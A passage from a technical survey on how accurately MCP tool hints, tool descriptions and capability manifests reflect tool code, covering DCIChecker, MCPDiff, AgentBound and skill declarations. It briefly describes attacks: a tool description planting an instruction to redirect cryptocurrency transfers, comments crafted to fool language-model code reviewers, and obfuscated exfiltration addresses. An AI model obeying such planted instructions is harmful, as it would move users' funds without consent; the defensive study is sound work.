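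Anthropic treats plugins differently because they consist of files. When an author publishes a new commit, Anthropic repeats its validation and security scan, and if the new version fails, the directory keeps serving the old one. Anthropic can therefore withhold the code itself, whereas with a remote server either company can withhold only the listing or the definition.

### A session-creating tool declared read-only

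A dispute on OpenAI's developer forum shows that even a simple hint can be hard to apply. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, Hyunje_kim reported that OpenAI had rejected an app because at least one tool's annotations did not seem to match its behaviour. OpenAI did not say which tool. Most of the app's tools only fetched and displayed information, so the developer concluded that the problem was a tool that created a session on the app's server. The developer had set readOnlyHint to true for this tool, which sent a POST request to open the session and accepted further actions within it. The server cleared old sessions regularly.

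The developer planned to change readOnlyHint to false. They also planned to set destructiveHint to false because each call only added a record, and openWorldHint to false because all writes stayed on their own server. This combination looks right under the November guidelines, since a tool that starts a stateful job or changes outside state isn't "read-only", even if the state is temporary. But no reply in the thread confirmed the three values.

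Another developer, ManuelDario, received different advice about a similar tool in *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*. ManuelDario said the tool "creates or retrieves" a checkout link or session with a payment provider, without placing an order or charging anyone. A reply signed Mark G. recommended setting readOnlyHint to true, saying that the tool neither creates nor changes data. But by ManuelDario's description, the tool may create a session. A hint has to cover every call, so the November definition points to false here too.

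Both tools are read-only if "data" means the user's orders and account, but neither is if it also includes records on the operator's server. Reading the code more carefully would not resolve this disagreement, because reviewers can agree about every request the tools send and still define "data" differently.

Vague rejections give developers a reason to over-declare, because they don't know which label the reviewer objects to. ManuelDario, whose app had been rejected five times, responded to the latest rejection by setting openWorldHint to true on every tool. Other developers also complained about vague rejections in the thread about submission improvements, and one of them had waited one to two weeks for each of four rejections. For published plugins, OpenAI's dashboard now shows the affected tool, the issue found, and the held definition alongside the live one.

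### An update tool that keeps old versions

A hypothetical tool called update_note replaces the text of a note, though the service keeps the previous text and lets the user restore it. The tool is clearly not read-only, but whether destructiveHint should be true depends on whose definition the auditor uses.

MCP contrasts destructive changes with purely additive ones. The tool's author could argue that it only adds a version to the history, but a user whose note now has different text could reasonably disagree. Anthropic's checklist leaves less room for the author's argument, because the tool modifies data. OpenAI's November guidelines list overwriting as a destructive effect and add that being able to undo an action does not by itself justify setting the destructive label to false.

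Other OpenAI documents are less strict. The review page reserves the hint for "irreversible outcomes", but lists overwriting as an example. OpenAI's *Define tools* extends the hint to outcomes that are difficult to reverse. Even then, the hint would not apply to this tool if restoring a note takes one click. *Define tools* also refers tool authors to the MCP schema for the "canonical" definitions.

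| Definition | Decisive wording | destructiveHint for update_note |
|---|---|---|
| MCP schema | Destructive, as opposed to additive | Arguable |
| Anthropic, checklist | Modifies or deletes data | True |
| OpenAI, guidelines | Overwriting counts; undo is not enough for false | True |
| OpenAI, review page | Irreversible, with overwriting as an example | Arguable |
| OpenAI, planning guide | Irreversible or difficult to reverse | False if restoring is easy |

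Even with perfect knowledge of the code, an auditor who found 100 tools like this one, all labelled non-destructive, could report 100 false labels or none, depending on the definition of "destructive". The auditor therefore has to choose a definition before counting and publish it with the results. The definition must also specify how long an old version has to remain available and who has to be able to restore it. If the service keeps only the last ten versions, a further edit permanently removes the oldest, and the tool is destructive under all five definitions.

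The definition of a label can also change over time. In August, OpenAI's submission instructions defined openWorldHint only for tools that write, based on whether they could change something publicly visible on the internet. By November, the guidelines also applied it to web searches that change nothing. On the forum, one reply tied the hint to effects visible to someone other than the current user, while Mark G. recommended it for anything that connects outside the local sandbox. A search tool labelled closed-world might therefore pass or fail depending on the definition used, even if its code stays the same.

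Authors who list one server in both directories face the same problem, because a server normally sends the same hints to every host. For update_note, they can set destructiveHint to true. A tool that only creates records is harder to label. OpenAI allows false for it, while the rule on hints in Anthropic's checklist covers reading, modifying and deleting but does not mention creating. Setting the hint to true would be cautious but could cause unnecessary prompts.

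### What other registries check

The official MCP registry checks who published a server. Model Context Protocol explains that publishers use GitHub, a DNS record or a file on their website to prove that they control a namespace, the first part of the server's name. Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a copy of the official rules, also includes a check that the publisher owns the package an entry points to. Anthropic does not require proof of domain ownership for its own directory, according to an Anthropic overview.

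Under its moderation policy, the MCP Registry removes only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers after publication. Its identity checks still help with interpreting labels, because a host that trusts a particular company can confirm that a label comes from that company, though not that the label is true.

Stacklok (2026) has proposed going further by comparing annotations with the server's source code. The company runs a curated registry of MCP servers packaged as containers, which customers deploy themselves. For each container, Stacklok verifies any cryptographic signatures and checks that it was built from the expected source code. In an April 2026 post, its chief executive, Craig McLuckie, called comparing annotations with that code the "natural next step". A question-and-answer section below the post describes the comparison as already taking place, but the post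 presents it as a plan and reports no results.

The plan would ensure that the code a checker reads is the code that runs, which Anthropic and OpenAI cannot do from outside a remote server. Customers could then automatically approve read-only tools from checked servers and apply MCP's pessimistic defaults to the rest. McLuckie wants a tool marked read-only to be "proven to not write to any external state". That would take an analysis that never misses a write, and the post does not explain how Stacklok would build one.

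## DCIChecker: comparing tool descriptions with their code

When a server's code is public, an outsider can compare it with what the author wrote about it. In June 2026, Shi and colleagues at Fudan University did this for tools from 2,214 servers, using a program called DCIChecker (DCI stands for description-code inconsistency). DCIChecker compares each tool's code with its name, input schema and prose description. It doesn't read annotation hints such as readOnlyHint, so its results don't directly measure how often those hints are false.

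### What counts as an inconsistency

Shi and colleagues divide what a tool does into functionality (Φ) and effects on its environment (Ψ). Each has a claimed version, taken from the description, and an actual version, taken from the code. A tool is inconsistent when

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

The condition on effects is the subset test, with a description in place of a label, so over-declared effects pass. Functionality has to match exactly, because the model chooses a tool by its described functionality. If the code doesn't provide that functionality, the model picks the wrong tool, whereas an unnecessary warning about an effect only leads to some extra caution.

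Exact matching also catches missing safeguards. One tool in the study submits orders to the MAX exchange. According to its description, the user must approve each order, but the code submits orders immediately. A test that checks only for undeclared effects could pass this tool, because the description discloses that it submits orders. DCIChecker can report the missing approval step as functionality that the author claimed but did not implement.

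There are seven subtypes. Most of the examples below are for a tool described as "Search local files by name."

| Subtype | Example |
|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | The tool also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | The description promises a cloud search too, but the code searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | The tool deletes the file |
| Ambiguous functionality | The description is only "Process local files." |
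| Resource overconsumption | The tool first builds an index of the whole disk |
| State mutation | The tool makes the folder writable by everyone |
| Data leakage | The tool uploads the search term to a server |

The last three are undeclared side effects. They overlap with the functional subtypes, since an undeclared cloud search also sends the search term to an outside company. Shi and colleagues count the cloud search as functionality and the upload as an effect, but a user who wanted the search term to stay on the machine would object to both.

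### From source code to a verdict

DCIChecker finds tools by looking for four ways of registering them in Python. In one of these, the development kit uses the function's docstring, an explanatory text at the top of the function, as the tool's description. Some authors apparently don't know this. Of the 19,200 tools found, 2,170 (11.3%) had no description, which left 17,030 to audit. In the npm servers that Afsar managed to start, only 7 of 2,766 tools lacked one.

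For each tool, DCIChecker collects the function that handles the call and the project's own functions that it calls, down to three levels. Shi and colleagues chose this limit after analyzing 9,975 tools, 15.4% of which reached the third level. Only 1,672 (4.7%) of the 35,780 further calls at that point led to more of the project's own code, so the researchers estimate that the limit captures over 95% of that code. Because the 4.7% is a share of calls, the missing code could belong to a few of the 1,537 tools that reached the limit or to nearly all of them.

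*Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in MCP tools, used much higher limits to trace 668 tools and found that 27 of them (4%) had calls more than three levels deep. This suggests that DCIChecker's limit excludes little code, if both programs count levels in the same way.

Code in outside libraries is a larger gap, since these libraries received 43.3% of the calls at the limit and DCIChecker doesn't read their code. To compensate, it keeps a list of sensitive operations, such as making network requests, reading passwords from the environment and starting other programs. It found 7,562 calls to these operations in 4,479 tools. Where it can, it also records their arguments, including the address a tool contacts. If the weather tool sent its reports through an analytics library that isn't on the list, the model would have to guess what the call does from its name.

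DCIChecker then gives the description and the collected code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two separate prompts. Under the direct prompt, the model looks for pairs in which the code is faithful to the description and scores their consistency from 0 to 100. Under the reverse prompt, it looks for deviations and scores inconsistency. Both prompts list the seven subtypes and require the model to explain its answer.

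If the two answers differ, even only in the subtype, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to have the model arbitrate. The model examines the code and description first, then both explanations, and considers whether the alleged mismatch is "a significant violation or a trivial nitpick". This makes DCIChecker more lenient than the formal definition, under which any undeclared effect counts as a mismatch. The prompts also define state mutation narrowly, as lasting changes made by a tool whose description implies that it only reads.

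DCIChecker's output can list only one functional subtype and one side effect. The weather tool has two undeclared effects, so DCIChecker could flag it but would report only one of them.

### What DCIChecker found

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of the 17,030 audited and 9.93% of all 19,200, which Shi and colleagues emphasise. The 11.2% figure is the better estimate of how often descriptions fail the test, because a tool with no description can't pass or fail. It flagged at least one tool on 775 servers (35.0%).

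The flagged tools are concentrated on a few servers. The 183 servers with three or more accounted for 1,150 of the 1,907 flagged tools. On servers with several flagged tools, about two thirds of these tools had the server's most common subtype. Shi and colleagues suggest that tool authors repeat the same mistake because of shared templates and habits. A registry that finds one inaccurate description therefore has good reason to check the server's other tools.

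Functional mismatches made up 75.2% of the cases. The largest subtype was overclaimed functionality, at 35.4%. The researchers attribute it to developers describing features they intended to build. These descriptions can waste a user's time, but they don't hide an effect.

Undeclared side effects made up the other 24.8%, or about 473 tools. This is 2.8% of the audited tools and the study's closest figure to a rate of under-declaration. It is probably too low, because Shi and colleagues count each tool under a single primary subtype, and five of the eight cases they describe in detail combine a functional mismatch with a side effect. One of these tools is described as converting a "local PDF file" but uploads it to an outside service. Another is supposed to repeat a message but also adds a secret key from the server's environment to its reply.

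### Recalculating the accuracy

To measure DCIChecker's accuracy, Shi and colleagues randomly selected 200 pairs of description and code that it had flagged as inconsistent and 200 that it had passed. Two of the researchers checked every pair, and a third settled disagreements. Eight of the flagged pairs were consistent, and five of the passed pairs were inconsistent. The researchers report a precision of 96.0% (192 of 200 flags were correct) and a recall of 97.5% (DCIChecker found 192 of the 197 inconsistent pairs in the sample).

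The precision also applies to the full audit, but the recall does not. Half of the test pairs were flagged, compared with only 11.2% in the audit. Each flagged pair in the test represents about 10 tools, while each passed pair represents about 76, so a miss should count roughly eight times as much as a correct flag. Scaling both halves up to their real size gives:

- correct flags: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831
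- missed inconsistencies: 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378
- recall: 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

DCIChecker therefore missed about one in six inconsistent tools, whereas the reported recall implies one in forty. Counting the missed tools and removing the false alarms raises the estimated share of inconsistent tools from 11.2% to 13.0%.

The recall estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only five misses. The exact 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 200 is 0.8% to 5.7%, or about 120 to 870 missed tools, which puts recall between 68% and 94%. One more miss would have lowered the recall estimate from 83% to 80%. Checking more flagged pairs would hardly help, but if the researchers checked 1,000 passed pairs and found the same miss rate, the interval for recall would narrow to about 77–88%. That interval still wouldn't account for mistakes by the people who labelled the pairs.

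A pass from DCIChecker is still useful to a registry because it reduces the chance that a description is inconsistent from about 13% to 2.5%. Shi and colleagues recommend that marketplaces reject clear mismatches. If a marketplace rejected everything DCIChecker flagged, about 76 of the 1,907 rejections would be wrong.

### What the second question and the arbitrator add

On the same 400 pairs, the direct question alone found 93 of the 197 real inconsistencies (47%) with 4 false alarms, while the reverse question alone found all 197 with 53 false alarms.

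The direct question flagged 97 pairs, the reverse question flagged 250, and the arbitrator decided the 153 pairs on which they disagreed. Since 250 − 97 = 153, the reverse question must have flagged every pair that the direct question flagged, and it alone flagged the disputed pairs. The arbitrator upheld 103 of the disputed flags and dismissed 50, and 144 of these decisions were right.

All five misses were among the 50 dismissed flags. In the full audit, the dismissed flags would correspond to about 3,800 tools. The reverse question alone would therefore have flagged about 5,700 tools, a third of those audited, and most of these flags would have been wrong.

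| Method | Precision, test set | Precision, full audit | Recall, test set | Recall, full audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 96% | 96% | 47% | 40% |
| Reverse question | 79% | 39% | 100% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96% | 96% | 97% | 83% |

The columns for the full audit are estimates with the same weighting as above, and they share its uncertainty.

A registry could treat the dismissed flags as unresolved and have people review them. By these estimates, one in ten of those flags would be a real inconsistency. None of the 150 test pairs that passed both questions was inconsistent, but a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of about 2%.

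A second test set had 280 consistent pairs and 280 with planted inconsistencies. A language model proposed three versions of each inconsistency, and a person picked the best. The direct question found 92% of the planted inconsistencies, compared with 47% of the real ones. A checker tested only on planted inconsistencies may therefore seem much better than it would be in practice.

### How language models judge code

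The direct question made the model too lenient, but other researchers have found language models too strict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether code met a written requirement. They used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when they also had to explain their verdict and propose a fix.

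The question's wording may mainly change how much evidence a model needs before it reports a problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes an experiment by Shahriar and colleagues in which eight models looked for vulnerabilities in code. Remarks such as a note that an earlier analysis had marked a function "SAFE" mainly changed how readily the models flagged code, and had less effect on how well they told vulnerable code from safe code. DCIChecker's results fit this explanation, because the reverse question flagged everything the direct question did and more. The arbitrator does more than change how much evidence is needed, since it settled most of the disputes correctly.

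A more structured prompt can also help. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) proposes that the model first list what the requirement demands and then check the code against each item. This made the model less likely to find faults in correct code. An auditor could likewise list a tool description's promises and disclosed effects before showing the model any code.

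Accuracy also depends on which code the model is given. SCAN-MCP, the vulnerability scanner in *Agent Smith in Action*, normally gives its model only the code relevant to each tool. With this step, the researchers confirmed 83% of its reports on 100 servers, compared with only 21% without it.

A dishonest author also has the advantage of writing the description, the code and the comments in the code. *Trusting the Tool* cites an attack called ALIBI, which uses comments with invented safety claims to get vulnerable code past language models. As a defense, hiding the comments from the model worked better than telling it to distrust them. The paper also cites a study that found no significant effect of hostile comments on frontier models in 100 samples, so the danger may depend on the model and the attack. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) notes that such cues could also improve detection.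 For example, a model might examine code more critically if the cues suggest that the author is a first-time contributor.

Shi and colleagues did not test DCIChecker on code written to evade detection, and they do not mention removing comments from the code. Their accuracy figures therefore apply to tools as authors currently publish them. If registries began rejecting tools that DCIChecker flagged, dishonest authors could run it themselves and revise their code until it passed.

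### The earlier study of 10,240 servers

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had already compared documentation with code in February, in *Don't believe everything you read*, using a program called MCPDiff. It traces chains of function calls through a server's code and has a language model summarise the features each chain implements. A language model also extracts the features described in the README and similar files. MCPDiff then converts both into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measures how similar they are.

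An undocumented feature in the code lowers the server's score. MCPDiff ignores features that are documented but missing from the code, because Li and colleagues were looking for concealed behaviour. Their four match levels depend on how much of the code's functionality agrees with the documentation.

| Match level | Agreement | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Complete | 5,303 | 51.8% |
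| Mostly | 80–100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| Partial | 40–80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Rare | Below 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

Li and colleagues treat the two lowest levels, which together contain 13.6% of the servers, as substantial mismatches. The comparable figure from DCIChecker is the 35.0% of servers with at least one flagged tool, because its 11.2% figure is a share of tools rather than servers.

Much of the difference between 13.6% and 35.0% could come from the cut-off. If every server below a full match counted as inconsistent, MCPDiff's rate would be 48.2%. DCIChecker also counts overclaimed functionality, which MCPDiff ignores, and it covers only Python servers. The share of servers with a partial or rare match also varied by marketplace. It was 11.3% for servers from MCP World and 22.3% for those from MCP Market.

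Popular servers did not have more complete documentation. Of the servers with fewer than 10 GitHub stars, 53.5% had a full match, compared with 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999 stars. Rare matches, however, were mostly among servers with few stars.

MCPDiff's results are less informative about what a model sees when it chooses a tool. For example, Li and colleagues found that the documentation of a server called longport-mcp didn't mention functions for submitting and cancelling financial orders. The omission could mislead a person deciding whether to install the server. But if the server offers a tool called submit_order, the model can already tell from the name what the tool does. Conversely, an undeclared write inside a single tool may hardly affect the score of a large server.

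Li and colleagues do not report how MCPDiff's verdicts compare with human judgements, so readers cannot correct the 13.6% in the way that DCIChecker's figures allow.

### Comparison with other scanners

Shi and colleagues compared DCIChecker with MCPDiff, which they had to rebuild from its published description, and with four security scanners. Agent Scan and MCP-Shield look for dangers specific to AI agents and MCP servers, while Bandit and Semgrep search code for insecure patterns.

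| Program | Real inconsistencies found (of 197) | Planted inconsistencies found (of 280) |
|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | 192 | 263 |
| MCPDiff, rebuilt | 90 | 112 |
| Agent Scan | 50 | 69 |
| Bandit | 34 | 58 |
| MCP-Shield | 21 | 8 |
| Semgrep | 5 | 12 |

The comparison on real tools is heavily biased towards DCIChecker. It could have missed at most five of the 197, since the other 192 were in the test set only because DCIChecker had flagged them. The planted inconsistencies are a fairer test, though the researchers built them around DCIChecker's seven subtypes.

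The results by subtype are more useful for effect labels than the totals. The rebuilt MCPDiff found 38 of 40 planted data leaks and 26 of 40 state mutations, but only 11 of 40 overclaimed functions, so it competes more closely with DCIChecker on under-declaration than it does overall. Bandit found 31 of the 40 data leaks by searching for code patterns, without comparing the code with its description. It would probably raise the same alarm if the tool's author had disclosed the upload, but Shi and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for the other programs.

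Cisco offers an open-source scanner similar in design to DCIChecker. It traces how data moves through a server's code, then has a language model compare this behaviour with the documentation. In *Agent Smith in Action*, the scanner made only two reports on 100 servers with 754 tools, and the researchers judged both false. If DCIChecker's rates held for these servers, about 84 of the 754 tools would have inaccurate descriptions, and undeclared side effects would be the main problem in about 21 of those.

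This shows that a lack of alerts from a security scanner is poor evidence that a tool's description is accurate. It doesn't prove that Cisco's scanner missed the inaccurate descriptions, because the study counted only vulnerabilities that the researchers could reproduce, and an inaccurate description need not be a vulnerability. Scanner alerts can also be unreliable. Afsar cites a study of running MCP servers in which a manual check confirmed fewer than half of the sampled alerts.

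### From descriptions to hints

A tool's description can be accurate while its hints are false. Suppose a tool's description says it deletes a note, but its author has set readOnlyHint to true. DCIChecker would pass the tool because the description matches the code, yet a host that relies on the hint would let the tool delete the note without asking the user. A tool can also have four correct hints and an inaccurate description, such as a search tool whose description overstates what it can do.

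The subtype counts can't be converted into error rates for hints either. State mutation is relevant to readOnlyHint, and data leakage is sometimes relevant to openWorldHint, but no hint corresponds to overclaimed functionality. Even the side-effect categories don't match the hints exactly. Shi and colleagues describe a tool that saves intermediate files while extracting text from a document. They classify this as resource overconsumption, but it would also make a read-only label false.

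Most of DCIChecker's method would also work for hints. An auditor could collect the same code and sensitive calls, then use one prompt to look for evidence that the tool modifies its environment and another to look for evidence that it doesn't. Part of the task would be easier because hints have only a few possible values, while descriptions can be vague. Vague descriptions were DCIChecker's weakest subtype, with 26 of 40 planted cases found. The auditor would still need to define terms such as "destructive". More than half of the tools in Afsar's random sample had no hints, so there would be fewer labels to check.

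Results from Yao and colleagues suggest that language models do well on specific questions with written rules. Their two models agreed on 95% of tools about what kind of confirmation the code required, but on only 89% about whether the tool was destructive. The researchers also prepared 54 cases with known answers: 20 real tools whose confirmation code or annotations they had edited, 4 unchanged tools, and 30 artificial servers. Both models classified the confirmation correctly in every case. These models were newer than the one in DCIChecker, so the wording of the question may not be the only reason they did well.

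That study also comes closest to testing the hints themselves. Its estimate of 5.4% (at least 10.6% including tools the extractor missed) is in effect the share of destructive tools that have a reassuring label but no confirmation step.

Neither figure shows how often a reassuring hint is false. Yao and colleagues started with destructive tools and looked at their hints, whereas a host sees the hint and needs to know whether the tool is destructive. Their extractor also flagged some tools because the author had set destructiveHint to true, which overrepresents correctly labelled tools in the sample. To find out how often "read-only" is false, researchers would have to draw a random sample of tools with that label and read their code. No published study seems to have done this.

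## Capability manifests: AgentBound and agent skills

A capability manifest is a list, shipped with a program, of what the program may do. Each entry, such as "write files" or "connect to the network", is a capability. A manifest can specify which files a server may open and which addresses it may contact, and it also covers reading. None of the four MCP hints covers any of these. Manifests are coarser than hints in one respect, because a manifest usually describes a whole server or package and can't show which tool writes files.

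*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses an analysis to draft manifests for MCP servers, for people to correct. In most work on agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads, the author writes the manifest and an analysis checks it.

### How AgentBound drafts and enforces a manifest

Bühler and colleagues modelled their list of capabilities on Android's permissions. It covers files, outgoing and incoming network connections, devices such as the camera and screen, and a few others, such as location and the clipboard. It also covers starting other programs and reading environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include secret keys. A server that fetches web pages needs only one capability, mcp.ac.network.client. The weather tool's server would need that capability and permission to write files.

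A program called AgentManifestGen writes the draft in two stages:

1. A small language model, GPT-5 mini, examines the server's code and documentation in five separate runs. In each run it describes the server and selects the capabilities it needs, with a reason for each.
2. A larger model, GPT-5, compares the five drafts with the code and writes the final manifest.

The program rejects any capability that is not on the list. It ignores dependency files to keep the input short, so it can miss the effects of outside libraries, as DCIChecker can. Bühler and colleagues drafted manifests for 296 popular servers twice, once with their own list and once with Android's. This cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest.

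The choice of list affected the results. With Android's list, 90.5% of the servers received the internet permission, but with AgentBound's list only 83.1% received the capability for outgoing connections. AgentBound has a separate capability for incoming connections, which may explain part of the gap. With Android's list, the generator also gave some servers permission to read text messages or use a camera. These servers controlled a phone attached to the computer, and on the computer itself they needed permission to run commands instead.

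AgentBox enforces the manifest by running the server in an isolated Docker container that initially has no access to the user's files or network. Before the server starts, the user narrows each general capability to a specific folder or address. AgentBox then makes only those folders visible and blocks connections to other addresses. If the agent requests a permission outside the manifest, AgentBox stops the run. The manifest is therefore an upper limit, and the user's choices normally allow less.

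For the weather tool, mcp.ac.network.client covers both the forecast query and the analytics report, and only the approved addresses distinguish them.

Bühler and colleagues measured less than a millisecond of delay per operation and a few tenths of a second at start-up. Their implementation handles files, environment variables and network access but not yet devices or the clipboard. It also installs the server's package before it restricts the network. Packages from npm can run scripts during installation, so a malicious one could send data out then.

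### How accurate the drafts are

To test the generator, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the most popular servers, spending about 20 minutes on each. Neither had written the servers, so these manifests are a second set of inferences from the code and documentation, not declarations by the servers' authors. Each researcher covered a different 24 servers, so the study can't show how often two careful people would disagree about the same server.

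Each manifest has 17 yes-or-no entries, for a total of 816 across the 48 servers. The generator matched the human answer on 787 of them (96.4%). It produced 28 manifests identical to the human ones, 14 with one difference and 6 with two to four. Of the 29 errors, 23 were omissions, which under enforcement would stop a server from doing something it needs to do but would not expose the user. The other 6 were additions, which would allow a server to do something it doesn't need to do.

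The 96.4% is less impressive than it looks, because most servers need few of the 17 capabilities. Bühler and colleagues do not report how many of the 816 entries were "absent", but their other figures give an estimate. In the generated manifests for all 296 servers, four capabilities were common: outgoing connections (83.1%), reading environment variables (79.6%), reading files (74.1%) and writing files (49.3%). If the 48 servers were typical:

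- capabilities per generated manifest, from these four alone: 0.831 + 0.796 + 0.741 + 0.493 ≈ 2.86
- "present" entries in the generated manifests: at least 48 × 2.86 ≈ 137
- "present" entries in the human manifests: at least 137 + 23 − 6 = 154
- "absent" entries in the human manifests: at most 816 − 154 = 662

A generator that marked every entry "absent" would therefore match up to about 81% of the entries while producing 48 empty manifests. AgentManifestGen does much better, with 29 errors instead of 154 or more. But its 23 omissions could be 15% of the capabilities the servers need, which matters more to users than their share of all entries.

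The precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.96 that Bühler and colleagues report don't fit the error counts. With 6 wrong additions, a precision of 0.94 implies about 100 listed capabilities, but with 23 omissions, a recall of 0.96 implies about 575 needed ones. The two figures may be averages over servers, but they cannot both have been calculated from the same pool of entries.

The researchers also sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers and asked whether they were correct and complete. 71 did not reply, 17 accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it and 4 were still discussing it. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is the share of acceptances among the 21 developers who accepted or rejected the manifest. With so few answers, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 95%. The developers who replied may also differ from those who didn't.

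The developers judged whole manifests, so the comparable figure from the manual check is the 58% (28 of 48) that were identical. The two checks also differ in the kinds of error they found. None of the developers mentioned a missing capability, although the researchers had found 23 omissions in the 48 most popular servers of the same group. Developers with inaccurate manifests may not have replied, or readers may notice an unnecessary entry more easily than a missing one. One developer, for example, pointed out that a server didn't need to read files because it only contacted online services. If people do overlook omissions in a plausible draft, having them check it will remove extra permissions more reliably than it adds missing ones.

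### What AgentBox blocked

Bühler and colleagues then ran deliberately malicious and vulnerable servers in AgentBox. One was a Google Maps server that an attacker had changed to contact a different address. The code assembled that address from character codes at run time. AgentBox blocked the connection because the server's permissions included only the real Google Maps address.

The protection came from the list of specific addresses, which neither accuracy check examined. The general manifest would not have been enough, because mcp.ac.network.client covers any address.

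The manifest for this test also came from the original, harmless version of the server. If the generator had read the altered code, it could have treated everything that code did as necessary. Such a manifest would list every effect the analysis found, so D would equal E and comparing them could not reveal a problem. Only a person who knows what a maps server should do could object to an entry. If that person is the dishonest author, nobody would object before the user sees the requested permissions.

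AgentBox failed to stop an attack that used a tool description on one server to exploit another server. A server for telling the time described its tool accurately but added an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a given account. The model could follow this instruction using a wallet tool on a different server, which had permission to make transfers. Neither server exceeded its manifest. AgentBox also failed to stop an SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, because the server had permission to use the database.

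### What skill authors declare

An agent skill is a folder with a file of prose instructions, SKILL.md, and often some scripts. When the agent loads the skill, it follows the instructions and can run the scripts with whatever access it already has. A skill does not need a separate server, so AgentBox, which wraps MCP servers, would not contain it.

The header of SKILL.md has an optional allowed-tools field, where the author can list tools that the agent may use without asking the user. The field resembles a manifest, but the agent can still call all other tools. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared this field with what skills can do. They scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, in July and August 2026. A language model read each skill's files and listed the capabilities it found evidence of.

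About half of the skills could run shell commands, which can do almost anything the user can do on the computer. The model found evidence of file reading in 35%, file writing in 31%, network access in 31% and access to credentials in 13%. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header (12.7%) declared any tools. Pandey and colleagues compared these declarations with the inferred capabilities in five classes, including shell, network and file access. They left out credentials and environment variables because the header field has no terms for them.

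| Declared tools compared with inferred capabilities | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 166 | 22% |
| Under-declared only | 300 | 39% |
| Over-declared only | 147 | 19% |
| Under-declared in one class, over-declared in another | 157 | 20% |

In all, 457 lists (59%) left something out and 304 (39%) included something unnecessary. Authors most often left out shell and network access, and most often over-declared file reading. Authors on ClawHub filled in the field almost twice as often as those on skillsmp, but 88% of their lists left something out, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

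The field requests advance approval and was never meant to be complete, so the 59% is not a rate of false labels. A careful author who wants the agent to ask before each shell command would leave the shell out of the list, and Pandey and colleagues would count the skill as under-declared even though the user still sees a prompt. Over-declaration is the riskier error here because it removes the prompt for a tool the skill does not need, whereas under-declaration is riskier with MCP hints.

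The inferences are also uncertain, because Pandey and colleagues did not measure how accurately the model recognised capabilities. They read 140 harmless-looking skills in full, but to check for missed threats rather than capability errors. They work with Metano Labs, which builds the scanner, and acknowledge that no outside party has evaluated it.

Test runs offer some support. Of the skills that declared tools, 91 used at least one comparable capability when an agent ran them in a sandbox, and 54 of those used one they had not declared. But most skills ran only once, with no comparison run of the agent alone, so some of this activity may have come from the agent itself. A single run also covers little of what a skill can do. For example, some skills contained a setup script that permanently changes the agent's configuration, but it never ran because no file in the skill mentioned it.

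Earlier studies of Android apps and browser extensions found that developers usually request more permissions than they need. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, so a developer who forgets one soon notices, while a skill works just as well with an incomplete list. If an agent enforced these lists, authors would probably fix the omissions and start declaring too much instead.

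### How SkillFortify checks a declaration

Since allowed-tools is a poor statement of effects, a useful check needs a better declaration to start from. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, proposes one as part of SkillFortify, an open-source program for analysing skills. A declaration assigns one of four levels of access to each of eight resources:

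- resources: filesystem, network, environment, shell, other skills, clipboard, browser and database
- levels: NONE < READ < WRITE < ADMIN

ADMIN adds the power to grant or withdraw other programs' access.

SkillFortify then infers a level for each resource from what it finds in the skill. A web address implies at least READ for the network, and an HTTP method that sends changes, such as POST, implies WRITE. A shell command implies WRITE for the shell. A reference to an environment variable implies READ for the environment, and words for file operations imply READ or WRITE for the filesystem. If several findings concern the same resource, SkillFortify uses the highest level.

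Let D(r) be the declared level for resource r and E(r) the inferred one. The skill passes if E(r) ≤ D(r) for every r. This is the subset test with levels added. Suppose the weather tool were a skill whose author had declared only READ for the network:

| Resource | Declared | Inferred | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | READ | WRITE | The script sends the city to the analytics service by POST | Violation |
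| Filesystem | NONE | WRITE | The script saves the city in a file | Violation |
| Other six | NONE | NONE | No evidence of use | Pass |

The levels distinguish the forecast query from the analytics report, which openWorldHint couldn't do. But the distinction depends on the HTTP method, so if the script put the city in the URL of a GET request, the inferred level would be READ and the report would pass the check. The declaration also can't name the recipient, so an author who has a good reason to declare WRITE for one service has declared it for every service.

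Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes the check never accesses a resource above its declared level. The proof has the same form as a soundness argument for an analysis, so it holds only if the inferred levels are never too low.

That condition is hard to meet. SkillFortify examines the commands, addresses, variables and code blocks it can extract from the skill's text. Bhardwaj states that the guarantee covers only those operations, so it excludes a command assembled from fragments at run time or an address stored in another file. A skill could therefore pass if it disguised its address the way the Google Maps server did. AgentBox would still block the connection, because it checks the address the program tries to reach.

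The check can also miss network access by shell commands. Under the rules that Bhardwaj lists, a skill that runs "git push" needs WRITE for the shell, but nothing in the command marks it as network access, even though it sends files to another computer. If the author had declared NONE for the network, the skill could pass the check and then exceed its declaration. SkillFortify could avoid this by assuming that every shell command might use every resource, but then about half the skills in the marketplaces that Pandey and colleagues studied would have to declare almost everything.

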